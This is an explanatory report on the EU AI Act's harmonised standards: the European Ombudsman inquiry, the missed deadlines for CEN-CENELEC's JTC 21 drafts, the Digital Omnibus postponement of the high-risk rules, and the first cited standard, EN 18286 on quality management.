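Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and announced two days later that she had found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its efforts to involve civil society more.

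The European Ombudsman was less satisfied on transparency. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. She put that request in the headline of the press release, rather than the finding in the Commission's favour.

The Commission therefore won on whether it had done its job properly, though the campaign group gained some support for more openness. The Commission can already pursue openness through its standardisation request, which obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured that small firms and civil society are properly represented. A future request could ask them to publish those reports, with a breakdown of who employs the experts. CEN and CENELEC could refuse, but they would then have to explain why the public should not know who writes rules that become part of EU law.

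## Why the standards are late and what the first one shows

In October 2024, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* reported that work on the standards was already going more slowly than participants had expected. It described publication "well before August 2026", when the high-risk rules were due to start applying, as crucial to give providers time to prepare. In August 2026, no standard for the Act had legal effect, and the EU had just postponed the rules.

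### Two missed deadlines

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025, according to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). In September 2024 they told the Commission about significant delays. By April 2025 they expected to finish in 2026, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.

The European Commission adopted the replacement request, *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), on 23 June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August. That left ten weeks for work that CEN and CENELEC expected to last into 2026, and they missed this deadline too. JTC 21's secretariat gave the new deadline as August 2026 in slides for national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Either this was a mistake or JTC 21 was working towards a later date.

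On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The proposal linked the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law has fixed dates instead:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
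| Products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates make planning easier, but if the standards slip again, the rules will apply without them unless legislators step in a second time.

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026, footnote). The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have applied. European Parliament Research gives the adoption date as 29 May, probably a slip for 29 June.

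The postponement will have effects beyond 2027, because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market. As amended, Article 111 applies the Act to older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect, so providers can keep selling new units of the same model. If the invented CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 and its design stayed the same, its provider could sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many providers will lose the exemption sooner because they keep redesigning their software, but the later start date still lets more systems qualify for it.

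### Why the drafting took so long

The JRC brief attributes the delay to disagreement over which new projects to start and what each should cover, which had tested the limits of how standards committees make decisions. The Commission's 2025 request describes the subject as "technically complex and novel". The secretariat's slides also describe it this way, and add that consensus takes time and that many of the committee's experts were new to drafting standards.

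All of these probably contributed, but the timetable deserves more of the blame than these accounts give it. EN 18286, the quality management standard, shows how long the last stages take. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025, and CEN-CENELEC adopted it a little over eight months later, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At the same pace, a standard due on 30 April 2025 would have needed a complete draft by mid-August 2024, about five weeks after the Official Journal published the final Act. The drafters had been able to work from the Commission's proposal since 2021, but they could not be sure of the final wording.

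The Commission already knew from the JRC's 2023 analysis that JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO and IEC texts, yet its first request allowed less than two years for the work. The need to cover risks to people rather than to organisations, which the brief stresses, was therefore one reason the work took so long. Covering them was probably worth the time, since the Commission later rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17.

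It is harder to judge whether the committee was too large. Its members came from more than 20 countries. A smaller group would have agreed faster but had a weaker claim to speak for everyone the standards affect. The committee seems to have had enough people but too few experienced drafters, since the secretariat asked national standards bodies to give newly appointed experts more support.

JTC 21 also worked on standards the Commission had not requested. A July 2026 list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website on standards and quality, includes a published standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, EN 18274, which is outside the ten requested areas. The requested standard on risk management was still a draft. ETUC reported a pause on new projects unrelated to the request from 30 September 2025, more than two years after the first request. An earlier pause might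 have helped a little, although experts who can describe an ethicist's skills would not necessarily have been able to write a robustness test.

### Did the drafts have the faults the brief warned of?

In the February 2025 review, officials found that the drafts' main faults were in their level of detail, coherence, structure and scope. The brief had warned of similar faults. The JRC published the brief and also helped with the review, so the review confirms those warnings less strongly than an independent one would have.

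The brief's most basic concern, organisational risk, was not among the first standard's main faults. JTC 21 had probably accepted the brief's point by then, since it had declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC.

The review was also meant to prevent late rejections. The European Commission says that when it relied on outside consultants, problems often surfaced only once a standard was being considered for citation. EN 18286 went from adoption to citation in about three months, so early comments may have helped, though this is only one case.

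### The dispute over speed

At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what CEN-CENELEC called an exceptional package of measures, intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft with a positive result at public enquiry to skip the formal vote.

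According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Members outside the drafting group would receive a nearly finished text, when its basic approach is much harder to change. If a draft skipped the vote, JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so a fault that a consumer group found during the enquiry could still appear in the published standard.

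CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that they had consulted the EU-funded organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. They said that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, that the enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication.

The history of EN 18286 partly supports the objectors. The standard did go to a formal vote, and its text appears to have changed after the enquiry. In the October 2025 draft previewed by iTeh Standards, the chapter on product development ends at clause 8.7 and the chapter on operation ends at 9.6. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of slides from July 2026, refers to clauses 8.9.3 and 9.7. Some of this may be renumbering, but if JTC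 21 had skipped the vote, any real improvements would have had to wait for a second version.

The Commission can still refuse to cite a poor standard, which limits the danger to the public. But a refusal could easily delay the standard by more time than skipping the vote saved.

### Why the Commission did not write the rules itself

The standards missed their August 2025 deadline, which met one of the conditions for common specifications. Another condition, that no standards are expected to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period, would have been harder to meet because CEN and CENELEC were promising standards for late 2026.

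The Commission gave the Ombudsman a different reason. It said it valued standardisation because the process reflects the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act, but any alternative would also have to be ready by the time the rules applied. That would be difficult, because officials writing common specifications would face the same technical questions as JTC 21, with fewer engineers to help them. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

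The recitals of the Digital Omnibus attribute the postponement partly to delays in standards, national authorities, common specifications and guidance. The law now requires the Commission to publish, by 1 August 2027, guidelines on combining the Act with other product laws. Guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the Annex III rules apply.

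### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The Commission cited EN 18286:2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026. It announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

The standard describes how a provider should organise itself to comply with the Act. The provider identifies the legal requirements that apply, decides which AI systems its quality management system covers and writes a compliance strategy. Managers assign responsibilities and make sure staff have the skills and resources they need. For each AI system, the provider then sets requirements, checks that the system meets them, manages the data and keeps technical documentation. After release, the provider has to manage suppliers and changes to the system, monitor it and respond to serious incidents.

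The provider of the CV-screening tool would therefore need written requirements, tests against them, a plan for monitoring the tool once recruiters use it, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The standard would not determine whether shortlisting women at 0.75 times the rate of men is acceptable. The provider would have to look for guidance on that in the unfinished standards on bias and datasets, and even those may not set a threshold.

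EN 18286 addresses Article 17, including the duties it takes from Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on serious incidents. The standard does not replace a risk management system under Article 9 or a conformity assessment. Following it therefore gives a provider no presumption that the AI system itself meets Articles 9 to 15.

Naderi and colleagues, who work for the British standards and certification company BSI, compare EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while an EN 18286 audit checks whether the provider's management system ensures that each AI system it covers complies with the Act. The two standards overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff and documents, but Naderi and colleagues find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or a strategy for conformity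 assessment.

EN 18286 also defines quality as meeting legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO 9000, the general vocabulary for quality management, defines it as meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties. BSI sells certification and training, so it has a commercial reason to present the new standard as a necessary addition. But the enquiry draft's table of contents supports the comparison, with separate clauses on legal requirements, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

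### How it compares with the brief

EN 18286 does well on the brief's first two characteristics. It treats harm to people as a failure of quality, and it covers a defined set of AI systems from the first idea to retirement. Its one weak point is that the annex on consulting people about fundamental rights was only informative in the enquiry draft, so a provider could have followed the standard without using the annex.

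It also works across sectors, as the brief called for. A medical device company can add the requirements to the quality system it already has under ISO 13485, the standard for its industry.

Precision is more difficult. The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped draft the standard, praised it in CEN-CENELEC's announcement for turning legal requirements into practical processes that can be verified. An assessor can check whether a provider has a procedure for testing its system and has followed it. Judging whether the procedure is good enough is harder, and the assessor will need the more technical standards to do it. The standard allows for the provider's size, and the Digital Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form of quality management that was previously open only to the smallest.

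Keeping up with the state of the art is fairly easy for a standard like EN 18286, because good procedures for documents and responsibilities change far more slowly than AI techniques. It is also too early to tell whether the standards work as a set. An annex to the enquiry draft explains how EN 18286 relates to the other harmonised standards, but the Commission has not cited any of them.

Quality management was also one of the easier areas because the drafters could learn from ISO 9001, ISO 13485 and parts of ISO/IEC 42001. They had no comparable model for managing risks to fundamental rights, so finishing EN 18286 is only weak evidence that JTC 21 can finish the other standards quickly.

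### The remaining drafts

On 21 October 2026 European Parliament Research described all the other requested standards as still under development. The July list from Portail Qualité, together with the BSI and Council slides, shows what they are:

| Subject | Draft |
| --- | --- |
| Risk management | prEN 18228, plus a separate checklist |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 |
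| Logging | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 in an earlier numbering |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | A framework, listed without a number |

The numbering changed because JTC 21 split one of its drafts. An older list from Portail Qualité has logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document.

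EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its public enquiry to citation. A draft moving at that speed would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 to gain legal effect by 2 December 2027, and providers would then have no time to prepare. Skipping the formal vote would shorten the process. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it if CEN and CENELEC miss their late-2026 target.

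### AI agents and general-purpose models

According to the brief, the standards should also work for systems built on general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus leaves little doubt that the high-risk rules can cover these systems, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. It lists the technologies that outside assessors can apply to assess, with one code for generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, and another for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". The codes define an assessor's field of work but set no technical requirements for the systems.

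EN 18286 can cover both kinds of system fairly easily, because its procedures do not depend on a particular technique. Providers can also use its supply chain clause to deal with a model bought from another company.

It is much less clear whether the technical drafts are suitable. Computer vision is the only type of AI system named in the titles above, though titles are weak evidence of what the drafts cover, and the drafts are confidential until public enquiry. Suppose an AI agent searches for job candidates, writes to them and books interviews. Comparing its shortlist with a recruiter's would miss a message that discouraged someone from applying. Logs would need to record each action, and human oversight would have to take effect before the agent sent the message. A standard written for systems that only rank CVs could legally apply to this agent but leave its provider to devise most of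 the tests.

A provider that builds on a general-purpose model also cannot rely on a harmonised standard for the model itself. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such a standard, and following its code of practice for these models does not give a presumption of conformity.
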